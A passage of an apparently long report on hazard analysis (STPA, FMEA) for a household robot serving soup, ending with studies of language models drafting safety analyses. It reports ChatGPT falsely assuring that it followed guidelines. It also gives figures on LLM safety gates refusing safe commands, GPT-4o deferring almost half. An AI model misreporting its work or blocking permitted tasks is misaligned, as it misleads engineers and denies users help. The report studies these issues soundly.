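Thomas warns that such calculations often assume failures are independent when they aren't. The space shuttle Challenger had a primary and a backup O-ring, and the cold affected both. The soup robot's voice command and stop button could also fail for the same reason. Suppose the recogniser misses "stop" once in 50 attempts and the resident can't reach the button once in 10. Multiplying these gives a one in 500 chance that both fail. But a resident who is bent over Mum with both hands under her shoulders is less able to reach the button and may also be harder to hear, so the true figure could be much higher.

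Thomas goes further and argues that a probability for a software error means little, because engineers who know about an error should fix it, and those who don't can't estimate its probability. This argument is less convincing for a language model, because nobody can simply correct the line of code responsible for an unsafe plan, and researchers can run the same request many times and count the unsafe plans, as the household tests did. But the resulting rate applies only to that scene and wording.

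STPA also has no step for ranking hazards, as Sulaman and colleagues note. In their FMEA, they score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number of up to 125. Such numbers can look more precise than they are. As printed, the detection score rises with the chance of catching the failure, which reverses the usual convention and would rank easily caught failures higher.

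*Risk Assessment of Humanoid Robot EVE-r3* (Jeeva, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, combines STPA and FMEA to assess a humanoid intended to help healthcare workers in the Netherlands. The analysis considers the user's abilities, differences between groups of users, and the robot's physical and social surroundings, which are the kinds of circumstances that STPA treats as context. FMEA adds risk values, which STPA alone does not provide. The combined method ranked the most serious risks in a different order from ordinary FMEA.

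The soup errand shows why the order might change. Suppose a team scores a slipping bowl at 2 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection. If the severity is 3 for a healthy adult who can step back and 5 for Mum in bed, the risk priority numbers are 24 and 40. The same worn pads would then deserve attention sooner in Mum's home. The new order isn't necessarily better, however, and it would take records of incidents or near misses to find out which is more accurate.

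STPA does not prove that an analysis is complete, and Guiochet says that no single technique can find every hazard. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with an extended version, DeepSTPA, and reports that the standard version found only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA finds more because its diagrams include how the machine-learning software is developed and finer details of how it works, but it is also more complex and takes longer.

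That comparison depends as much on where analysts draw the boundary as on the method, since standard STPA allows them to add developers to the control structure. The soup analysis left developers out. Neither the STPA table nor the FMEA has a row for a manufacturer's update that makes the planner use "hand over" where the old version would have asked first.

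## How much work the analysis takes

The soup analysis traced only three unsafe control actions (UCAs) back to their causes. A draft STPA from the University of York is much more extensive. It covers a collaborative robot, or "cobot", which works beside people without a safety cage. A factory worker hands the cobot a component, and the cobot processes it. For this one task, the draft lists 7 hazards, 70 UCAs and 179 causal factors, or possible reasons for the UCAs.

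### From one hazard to its causes

One hazard is that a component isn't secure while the cobot is working with it. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, York's commentary on the draft, Lesage links this hazard to an unsafe control action in which the cobot lets go too early during a handover. The component may be slippery, too heavy or the wrong shape for the cobot to hold. Whoever configured the cobot may have left out a check that the component is secure, or may have assumed a different type of component.

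Writing down the hazard takes one sentence. An analyst has to think through a handover to find the UCA. Finding the causes requires people who know the gripper, the configuration software and the components, and each cause needs its own remedy, since a weight limit doesn't fix a missing check. Most of the work therefore comes at the end, where the draft has about 2.6 causes for every UCA. An engineer who spent an hour on each of the 179 causes would need about four and a half working weeks.

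Lesage analyses people's decisions in the same way. If nobody trains a new operator, they may not recognise the cobot's signals or know which areas are safe. One possible cause is that nobody noticed the need for training, perhaps because the operator has just changed jobs. A robotics engineer is unlikely to know how the factory keeps its training records, so the team needs someone who does.

Even a list of 179 causes may be incomplete, because, as Lesage points out, STPA has no criterion for completeness. Lesage adds that the causes for a generic cobot remain imprecise until somebody specifies the process it works on. Long lists also make clerical errors more likely. In Lesage's example, the early release is UCA8-D-1, but the labels of its causes begin with HCF7-D-1, which refers to a different command.

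### Counting the soup errand

The soup errand has 14 control actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 56 questions. The worked table covers 28 of them and lists 24 UCAs. If the other 28 produced as many, there would be 48 UCAs and, at York's rate, about 120 causes. This estimate is rough because York's cobot does a different job and a single question can have several answers.

Each of the 56 questions is open-ended, so an analyst who asks when "release grip" would be dangerous may think of one context and stop there. A full set of context tables, like the short one for releasing the bowl, makes it harder to stop early. Petzold and von Hanxleden give each control action its own table, with a column for every variable in the controller's process model and a row for every combination of values.

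Suppose the analyst describes the bedroom scene with five yes-or-no facts:

- the soup is scalding
- the bowl is above a person
- something other than the gripper is securely carrying the bowl's full weight
- Mum is ready to eat
- the resident is close enough for a falling bowl to splash them

Five such facts have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the tables for all 14 control actions have 14 × 32 = 448 rows. In each row, the analyst has to decide whether giving the command is hazardous and whether withholding it is. With A control actions and n yes-or-no facts, the number of judgements is

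2 × A × 2ⁿ,

which is 896 for the soup errand. At a minute each, they would take about 15 hours. A sixth fact would double the total, and ten facts would bring it to 28,672. These figures still leave out timing and duration. Petzold and von Hanxleden use six types of UCA, which would mean up to 2,688 judgements for the original five facts, although the two duration types apply only to commands that last.

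### Merging rows, and what disappears

Few analysts would fill in all 448 rows, because many rows have the same answer for the same reason. Thomas, who proposed context tables, shows this with the command to open a train's doors. Whether the command is hazardous depends on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform, which gives eight combinations. Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other two facts are, so Thomas enters "doesn't matter" for both. Merging rows this way reduces the table to four rows.

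The 32 combinations for the soup robot's "release grip" shrink even more, to five rows, none of which depends on whether Mum is ready to eat.

| Full weight securely carried by something else | Soup scalding | Bowl above a person | Resident close by | If the grip opens | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No hazard | 16 |
| No | No | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No listed hazard | 8 |
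| No | Yes | Yes | Doesn't matter | H-1 | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | H-1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | No | No listed hazard | 2 |

The second row shows a mistake in the original analysis. A bowl of cool soup could still hurt Mum if it fell on her, but none of the four hazards covers a falling object. An analyst who considered only scalding soup would not have noticed this omission. The analyst now has to add a hazard and check the other tables against it.

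Merging can also hide an assumption. Thomas's more detailed table treats opening the doors of a moving train as hazardous even in an emergency, on the assumption that passengers can escape into another carriage. The shorter table replaces the emergency entry with "doesn't matter" and omits the assumption. If the railway later ran a single-carriage train, nobody reading the shorter table would know to recheck that row.

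Software can generate the full list of combinations, and Thomas describes the engineers' part as trimming the harmless ones. This is enough only if the table has a column for every fact that matters. Thomas takes the columns from the hazards, which is a good start, but the table above has no column for whether the bowl is greasy.

### What practitioners found hard

In *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021) studied a heavy-duty robot arm on a mobile base. The base drives itself between jobs, stands still while an operator guides the arm by hand, and moves sideways with the operator during drilling. To keep the example manageable, they analysed only the controller that steers and drives the base.

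That controller's process model has six variables, one with three values and five with two, so there are 96 combinations. Checking both "given" and "not given" for each of the four commands in the researchers' table would take 768 judgements. The table has 33 rows and omits an important case, in which a person is close to the robot while the safety-stop signal is off and everything else is normal. This would happen if the stop sensor failed to detect someone.

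One of the rows they did include shows why analysts shouldn't merge combinations just because they are harmless at the time. In that row, the safety stop is active, the robot is in the wrong mode and its position signal is wrong. Nobody is in danger because nothing moves, but the stop hides both faults, which take effect when it ends. The researchers concluded that the robot must clearly signal its mode and whether a safety stop is active. An analyst who had marked the other facts "doesn't matter" whenever the robot was stationary would have missed this requirement.

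Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that a full STPA takes substantial time and staff, but argue that any thorough safety analysis does. A full STPA would have to cover the arm, the operator and the other controllers. They would use a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, to check every combination for every controller.

Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues applied STPA to a collaborative robot and an autonomous mobile robot because real examples and practical guidance were hard to find (*Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, 2023). They stress correct vocabulary, discuss how to build confidence in the results, and distinguish analysing a new system from analysing an existing one.

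All three points apply to home robots. The vocabulary takes time to learn because the terms have similar meanings. Lesage also finds the difference between a UCA's context and its cause subtle, and Negri's warehouse analysis mixed the two. It is hard to be confident in an analysis without a test for completeness. Acting on the findings also costs less before the design is final. If analysts find by then that the soup robot has no "put down" command, the manufacturer can fix this by adding a line to the specification. Once the robot is on sale, the manufacturer has to develop, test and distribute a new skill.

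Pissoort and colleagues also provide a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems. Reusing it would save time, but mostly in the first step, where York's draft has only 7 entries.

Analysts have more trouble with the last step, building loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for these scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck at this step. Reviewers can also use the structure to look for gaps.

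*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), which draws on several analyses at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, reports that UCAs and loss scenarios sometimes number in the hundreds or thousands. Berger recommends a team led by someone who knows STPA, with at least one expert on the system. Writing the documentation as a group can be slow because it is mostly text, so Berger suggests that the STPA specialist write while the others offer ideas and check the result, preferably face to face for the first two steps.

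### Published hours

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published count of the person-hours needed for an STPA of a home robot. The closest figure is Peper's rough estimate of 300 person-hours for the aerospace factory. The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment used almost all of their allotted two hours and produced only a list of software requirements.

*A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) describes systems-based methods as "orders of magnitude less expensive". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Peper's estimates differ by a factor of about three, and the students took longer with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees. Leveson may mean the cost of the whole project, since finding a design flaw early can save far more than the analysis costs. A manufacturer deciding how many people to assign to the analysis still has no measured figure.

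For the soup errand, one person would need 15 hours for the judgements and 60 hours for the 120 causes, at half an hour each, or about 75 hours in total. If a team of three worked together throughout, that would be 225 person-hours. One errand could therefore take a small team about two weeks, although the times per item are guesses and the total leaves out testing.

### Analysing skills instead of errands

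Analysing each skill once keeps the list of analyses short. No manufacturer can spend two weeks analysing every request. The soup errand takes seven planner commands in a row, and the planner's six commands can form almost 280,000 sequences of that length, before counting the different objects and rooms.

Skills that each pass their own analysis can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose the planner turns on the hob, has the robot grasp the pan, pour the soup and pick up the bowl, and then sends it to the bedroom. The hob is still on in an empty kitchen. Checking each skill against the one before it would miss this hazard, because three other commands come between "set hob" and "navigate".

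A better check is to record the state each skill leaves behind, such as a hot hob, a full bowl or an open drawer, and compare it with the conditions every later skill relies on. Six commands give 36 ordered pairs, including each command followed by itself, so checking them all is feasible. Some hazards arise only from three skills together, though. The robot might fill a bowl to the brim, spill some over the side while driving across a door sill, and hand Mum a bowl that is now slippery. The bowl would have stayed dry if the robot had filled it only halfway or handed it over in the kitchen, before crossing the sill.

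*On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2024), an interview study at Volvo Cars, describes a similar problem, in which a team that analyses one subsystem has to make assumptions about everything outside it. Lesage likewise warns that dividing a system makes the analysis more manageable but may leave out properties that emerge only from the whole. If a team writes its assumptions down, another team can at least check them. For example, the "navigate" team can object if the "hand over" team writes "the outside of the bowl is dry".

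### Starting with a simple diagram

Analysts can also begin with a rough control structure and add detail where they find hazards. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* recommends adding complexity in stages. For the soup errand, the first diagram might show only the resident, the robot and Mum. The analyst would soon find that "serve soup" is dangerous when Mum can't hold the bowl, and would split that command into navigating, handing over and releasing the grip. The analyst could wait longer before splitting "drive to the kitchen with an empty gripper".

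This saves work only if the analyst is right about which branches are harmless. As with HAZOP-UML, a diagram with one box for the robot hides any gap between the planner and the low-level controller. "Stop" might look safe on such a diagram, and the analyst would then never examine the branch in which the robot freezes with the bowl tilted. A sensible rule is to leave a command unrefined only if it would be harmless however the robot carried it out. Under that rule, the analyst would refine "stop" from the beginning.

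### Offering fewer tasks

Berger suggests narrowing an analysis in ways such as leaving maintenance for a separate study, reducing the number of moving vehicles and people, or covering only certain weather. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* (Berger, Buysse and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis of mobile factory robots to three scenarios and to losses from collisions. Collisions are a reasonable focus for robots that drive around a factory, but in a home, soup can scald Mum without the robot hitting anything.

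For a home robot, keeping a fact about the scene constant eliminates more rows than removing a command. Without "pour", the soup tables would shrink from 448 rows to 416. If the robot served only soup too cool to scald, one of the five facts would always be "no" and 224 rows would remain. But the robot would have to measure the temperature before every handover. If it only assumed the soup was cool, the 224 missing rows would describe real situations that nobody had analysed.

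A resident can also combine allowed tasks into a blocked one. A manufacturer might block "serve hot soup" but allow "heat food" and "fetch bowl". A resident who asks for the two allowed tasks in turn gets hot soup without the precautions that a proper analysis would have added. The software therefore has to limit what the robot carries and to whom, whatever the task is called. Refusals also need analysis, because Mum may have nobody else to bring her dinner [H-4].

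### Ranking instead of cutting

Another option is to find all the UCAs but follow up only the worst. The method in Berger's guide gives each UCA a score,

RPN = SV × ATR × SOK,

where SV is the severity, ATR reflects how little time there is to respond, and SOK reflects how poorly the analyst understands the UCA. Each runs from 1 to 5. Analysts then look for loss scenarios only for UCAs with high scores.

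Scoring also takes time. Berger found that it shifted the work instead of reducing it, although the ranking later helped engineers decide what to fix. Multiplying the scores can also rank a moderate UCA above a severe one. A severe scald that happens instantly and that the analyst fully understands scores 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, while a moderate UCA with 3 on all three factors scores 27. A team that uses such scores should follow up every UCA with the highest severity, whatever its total.

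A University of Queensland comparison of hazard analysis methods for autonomous mining suggests combining parts of several methods instead of completing each one. For the soup robot, a team could use STPA for the handover and a short FMEA for the gripper and the hob switch, where worn or stuck parts are the main concern.

### What to redo after a change

Negri also criticises classical safety standards for treating validation as a one-time task. A home robot may get a new planner model or a new skill, or a new person may move into the home, and each change affects a different part of the analysis.

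| Change | Usually stays the same | Needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| New planner model with the same commands and feedback | Losses, hazards, control structure, UCA table | Loss scenarios that depend on how the planner chooses; every test of the planner |
| New skill, such as "put down" | Losses and most existing UCAs | Control structure; a new row in the UCA table; combinations with other skills; tests of when the planner chooses it |
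| Retrained handover skill | UCA table, if the skill's commands and feedback are the same | Loss scenarios and tests for the handover; the list of what the skill leaves behind |
| New person, pet or furniture | The list of commands | Contexts in every affected row; possibly losses and hazards; tests in the changed scene |

Replacing the planner model changes little in the written analysis. Handing a full bowl to someone who can't hold it, for example, is dangerous whichever model gives the command. But the tests have to be repeated. The worked table has nine UCAs for the planner's "set hob", "hand over" and "abort skill" commands. At 300 runs each, as in the proposed handover test, testing a new model takes 2,700 runs for just one scene and one wording per UCA. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but only for behaviour that the simulator reproduces well.

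The "put down" skill solved the problem of Mum's weak grip, but it needs its own check, which adds four questions and 32 context table rows. It also increases the number of ordered pairs of skills from 36 to 49. One of the 13 new pairs is "put down" followed by "navigate", which may leave a hot bowl unattended on a bed table.

Changes in the home can affect more rows than other changes, even though the software stays the same. If the family gets a dog, "the dog is underfoot" is a sixth fact, which doubles the full tables from 448 rows to 896. Merging would remove most of the new rows, since the dog makes no difference to "set hob", but somebody has to go through the commands to find out. The manufacturer won't hear about the dog unless someone reports it. Mum's grip may get weaker without anything in the house looking different. The analysis should therefore list the conditions it depends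 on, and the robot should check those it can measure and regularly ask the family about the rest.

To find the affected entries, analysts need links from each cause to its UCA, hazard and loss, and to the design and tests. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* describes full traceability as easy to maintain, but Berger found the links hard to follow in Excel and Visio, though both were practical for writing up the analyses. Berger recommends trying dedicated software. In *Analysing the Safety and Security of a UV-C Disinfection Robot*, Nurchalifah, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) stored their analysis of a household robot as a graph of linked entries, which they could search automatically for hazardous scenarios and gaps. The same kind of search could list every entry that mentions the handover skill.

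Readers need more than the report's date to tell whether an analysis is still current. mcp-loxone's *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2026), one developer's analysis of software that lets AI assistants control lights, door locks and other devices in a home, identifies the exact version of the code it covers. A home robot's analysis should identify the versions of the planner model and each skill, and record when someone last confirmed what the user profile says about Mum's grip.

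## Using language models to do the analysis

A small team can take days to do an STPA of one errand, and it spends much of that time writing short sentences in a fixed format. Language models write such sentences quickly, so a manufacturer may want one to draft the analysis. One model would then choose the robot's commands, and either the same model or another would look for the dangers in them.

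Some parts of the method suit a model better than others.

| Part of the analysis | What a model can draft | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Suggestions based on similar products | Which outcomes the household won't accept |
| Hazards | Possible wordings | Whether each one is a state of the whole system |
| Control structure | A diagram based on design documents | Whether the real robot sends those commands and signals |
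| Unsafe control actions | An entry for every command and type | Whether the context is dangerous, and which contexts are missing |
| Loss scenarios | Possible causes | Whether the cause can occur in this design, and what to change |

The control structure needs the most care because a model's training data covers hot soup and weak grips, but not how this robot puts "wait" in a queue. Someone who knows the software has to add the queue to the diagram. A model could then plausibly draft UCA-1.

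### Early attempts with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, proposed that people and language models analyse hazards together, for example in brainstorming sessions. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried this with ChatGPT, applying STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published expert analyses. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but that repeated exchanges between experts and ChatGPT might do better than experts alone. Prompts written for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

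The results were worse in a session at MIT, where Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. One of the hazards it listed was "Thermal Control System Malfunction". That is a component failure, whereas an STPA hazard would be a state of the whole satellite, such as entering an orbit from which it can't recover. When Thomas pointed out that the system was the satellite, ChatGPT's next answer included a failure of the "Satellite's onboard processing unit" and an assurance that it had followed the guidelines.

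ChatGPT took 22 prompts and about two hours to produce two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA would need 10 to 20 minutes for this part, after 20 to 30 minutes of learning the method. This was one session with plain prompts and a model that is now old, so the timing is weak evidence about current models. The mistake is still worth checking for, which in the soup errand would mean listing "gripper malfunction" instead of H-1, scalding liquid where it can spill on a person.

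### Drafting from a finished diagram

Later researchers gave the model a narrower job. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people define the losses, hazards and control structure. GPT-4o then receives a picture of the control structure diagram, the lists of losses and hazards, and some examples, and drafts the UCAs and loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 100 of its drafts for the aircraft wheel brake in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

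| Draft | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The annotators rated the loss scenarios too generously. The researchers' list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, including one in which a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The UCAs have problems too. One of the first five is that the brake's control unit doesn't engage automatic braking "when required". This gives no real context, and GPT-4o linked it to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together.

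The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may have learned from the handbook's examples in training, since the handbook is public. They also counted how many drafts were good, but not how many dangers the drafts missed.

GPT-4o did better at suggesting links between losses and hazards. It agreed with the handbook on 66 of 75 possible links, and the other nine were links it suggested that the handbook doesn't have. At least one of the nine looks right, because it connects the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Suggesting links is a good job for a model because a person can check each one in seconds.

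Models do worse when they run the whole analysis. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out an STPA without help. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each UCA has to refer back to a hazard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites another study in which about half of the UCAs drafted by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert.

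### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

Ordinary software can stop a model from skipping cells in the UCA table. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. A program then creates one cell for every combination of controller, command and type of UCA, and the model has to fill each cell with a UCA or a reason why none applies. The soup errand would have 56 cells. Other checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and any claim that the analysis is complete.

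But the program can't create slots for a command that is missing from the diagram. The researchers ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o averaged 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Each command can have at most four UCAs, so 183 UCAs require at least 46 commands, while 45 could come from as few as 12. Much of the difference therefore probably arises when the model draws the control structure, before the program creates any slots.

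A slot can also be filled but still lack contexts the analysis needs. For "release grip, given", the model might describe only Mum touching the bowl without carrying its weight, or only a greasy bowl, when the analysis needs both.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. Its controllers include the language model, the checking software and the engineer on call. One danger is that someone emails a report before fixing the errors the checks found. The researchers derived eight rules from such dangers, including one that blocks exporting a report with errors and another that requires logging every call to the model.

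When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, their combined results matched all eight rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched three. The researchers conclude that strong models can derive the rules from the tool's design, but the models' instructions already contained all eight. In another run, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched six rules without such instructions, so model strength can't be the whole explanation. The matching software also looks for key phrases, which favours longer analyses.

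A more useful test used 20 requests that the researchers wrote to provoke bad analysis, for example by citing invented safety standards. Adding 21 rules about safety analysis to the instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. No safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses, so nobody knows how many hazards it misses.

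### Hours saved and hazards missed

Of these STPA studies, only Thomas's compares working time, and ChatGPT was slower. None tests the leading models of late 2026. The closest figures come from the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers rate how dangerous a malfunction would be in various driving situations.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reports that a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with a language model took up to 80% less time than a manual one and identified 20% more hazards on average. The 20% figure doesn't show what the model missed, since a longer list can still leave out hazards that the manual analysis found. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a process in which engineers review the model's work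 at set points. In a small manufacturing case, the process took less expert effort than traditional workshops but produced a less complete list than experts working without the model.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on HARA cases from industry. In every case, the car produces drive force nobody asked for, and only the driving situation changes. The models nearly always identified who was at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the situation would lead to harm, with a best average score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but by this measure the descriptions rarely matched the experts' reasoning.

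The models also had to rate the risk in each case. The best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. Without written reasoning, the models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. Asking them to write out their reasoning first raised the rate of this dangerous error to 41.0%.

STPA doesn't use these ratings, but the models' main errors would matter in a UCA table too. The models left out important facts about the scene and misjudged whether people could avoid the harm. In the soup errand, "release grip" is dangerous because the bowl is above the bed and Mum can't get out of the way. A model that left out either fact could miss the UCA.

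### ARGOS: hazard scenarios for household tasks

Two systems from 2026 use language models to find hazards for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Neither is a form of STPA, because neither models the robot's controllers and the feedback between them.

The first, ARGOS, turns a household task into hazard scenarios and then into safety requirements. One example Chen and colleagues give is "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing".

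1. Software picks out the main elements of the task, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. It looks them up in a set of rules that experts wrote. One rule is that a child can accelerate sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds.
3. A language model describes an accident that depends on a combination of these facts. Here, the child darts towards the robot, the robot brakes hard, and the soup scalds the child.
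4. The model uses the accident, the relevant safety standards and the robot's physical limits to write a requirement. In this case, the robot must limit how hard it brakes when it is carrying something hot.

The scenario is a good one. Like UCA-3, it involves a safety stop that causes the injury. But the requirement creates a new danger, because gentle braking could keep the soup in the bowl and drive the robot into the child. A robot moving at 1 metre per second stops in about 13 centimetres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but needs 50 centimetres at 1 metre per second squared. An STPA table would have braking too hard and braking too late in the same row, which would prompt the analyst to look for another solution, such as a lid or a lower speed near children.

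Chen and colleagues generated 365 scenarios from 48 tasks. Three people then scored 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

A language model used as a judge also ranked ARGOS first, but it generally gave higher scores than the human reviewers did and rated the step-by-step prompt above the plain one. For one task, the step-by-step prompt produced six versions of the same slipping accident, the kind of output the human reviewers called "Correct Nonsense". The study has no list of hazards found by experts for comparison, so it can't show which hazards ARGOS misses.

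Its rules and instructions have some gaps. In the published examples of the rules, the entry for people aged 65 or over covers eyesight, reaction time and balance, but not weak grip, which appears only under "drowsy". The instructions also forbid the model from adding any object or event that the task description doesn't mention. This keeps far-fetched accidents out of the analysis, but it also excludes Mum sliding down her pillows and the resident saying "wait", unless someone has already thought to include them in the description.

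### SafeGate: a check on each command

ARGOS produces requirements for engineers, while SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, determines whether the robot should accept a particular command. The first of SafeGate's six stages is a matrix of three levels and four kinds of hazard.

1. A language model works through the 12 combinations and lists the hazards, along with any important facts it doesn't have.
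2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that contains conditions for preventing it. The researchers wrote the first set of templates.
3. Fixed rules settle the outcome. SafeGate rejects a command if it has a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers the command if an important fact is missing or a hazard has no template. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the conditions into a "contract". Some must always hold, some must hold before a particular action, and others trigger a halt.
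5. The planner writes a plan, and a program checks each step against the contract.
6. While the robot works, a monitor checks the conditions before and after each action.

SafeGate could help with the command "Heat the soup and bring it to Mum". The model has to list unknown facts about the user instead of assuming they are harmless, so SafeGate might ask whether Mum can hold a full bowl.

The researchers tested the first three stages on 230 commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models that each used a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints.

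| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate has the best balance between accepting safe commands and rejecting unsafe ones. It accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, though with a sample of that size the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%. It also blocked every task in 30 simulated scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done as well.

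The result for ambiguous commands is more worrying. SafeGate asked for clarification only about a quarter of the time, when it should always ask. GPT-4o asked far more often, but it also deferred almost half of the safe commands, which few households would tolerate. For Mum's soup, though, an unnecessary question does much less harm than a wrong guess about her grip.

SafeGate differs from STPA most clearly in its monitor, which halts the robot immediately if a condition fails and rejects every later action. If the bowl is tilted above Mum when the robot halts, the halt is UCA-3 again. Unlike STPA, SafeGate has no step for asking when halting would do harm. The monitor also checks only before and after each action, so it would not check when the resident says "wait" six seconds into a ten-second handover.

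Engineers could use the two methods together by turning STPA constraints into SafeGate templates. Constraint C-2, for example, would become the condition that the robot may release the bowl only when something else is securely carrying its full weight. SafeGate's plan checker tracks facts such as where objects are, whether they are hot and what the robot is holding. Engineers would have to add what is carrying the bowl's weight to these facts, and the robot would need a reliable way to measure it.

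### When the analyst and the planner miss the same danger

The main objection to using a language model as the analyst is that it may miss the same hazards as the planner. Suppose the planner has the robot hand Mum a full bowl because it doesn't connect her weak grip with the weight of the soup. A similar model might leave that handover out of the UCA table for the same reason. The table would look complete, so nobody would write a constraint for the handover or test the planner's choice.

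This won't always happen. In the household planning tests, models often recognised a hazard when researchers asked about it but ignored it during a chore. An analysis asks about hazards directly, so it could catch dangers that the planner neglects. It is less likely to catch dangers that depend on facts neither model has, such as the queue for "wait" or the rule that treats a force of 1 newton as a firm hold. SafeGate's fixed rules can't compensate, because they act only on what the model reports. If the model reports no hazards and no missing facts, SafeGate authorises the command.

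The usual reply is that people review the model's work. Qi and colleagues expect each side to fill the other's gaps, with the model recalling well-documented risks that an analyst overlooks and the analyst supplying risks specific to the system. How much this helps depends on what the person finds among the hazards that the model missed. If the model finds a share m of all the hazards and the person finds a share r of the rest, together they find

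m + (1 − m) · r.

Suppose the model finds 60% of the hazards and a person working alone would find 70%. If the person also finds 70% of the hazards the model missed, they find 88% between them. If reading the model's draft first reduces that share of missed hazards to 25%, they find 70% between them, the same as the person alone. Below 25%, the draft makes the analysis worse. These figures are invented, and no STPA study has measured what share of the model's missed hazards a person finds after reading its draft.

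Siddique gives several reasons why it might fall, using a robot for elder care as an example. A draft about collisions and mechanical faults can draw attention away from how someone with dementia might respond to the robot. Siddique estimates that checking the draft takes up 60 to 70% of a reviewer's effort, which leaves less time to look for what isn't in it. Reviewers may doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if the model didn't list it, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

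Siddique's account is a theory, without measurements of safety engineers at work. It draws on a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't checking UCA tables, but the result makes the concern credible.

The evidence on human review of hazard analyses is mixed. The reviewers of ARGOS noticed repetition that the model judge had rewarded, but the annotators of the wheel-brake analysis accepted a satellite fault as useful. Thomas treats the reviewer as a controller and counts "accepts incorrect or incomplete results" among the reviewer's UCAs. One possible cause is that the model produces so many results that the reviewer looks only for obvious mistakes.

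The order of work may therefore matter as much as the reviewer's skill. People can analyse the system before they see the model's analysis, then combine the two or ask the model what they missed. This saves less time than reviewing a draft, because people still do a full analysis. A manufacturer could reserve this approach for commands that involve contact with a person, such as "hand over", "release grip" and the stop commands.

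A second language model is a limited check on the first, because models that learned from similar texts may omit the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can compare analyses from several models, but it relies on shared words, so it can mistake different wordings for disagreement.

Physical tests are more independent. Engineers could fill the bowl with cold water and ask people with weak grips to rest their fingers on the rim. If the gripper opens, the test reveals the danger even if no model listed it. Reports of near misses can also reveal dangers the models missed, as can talking with the family about what Mum finds difficult.

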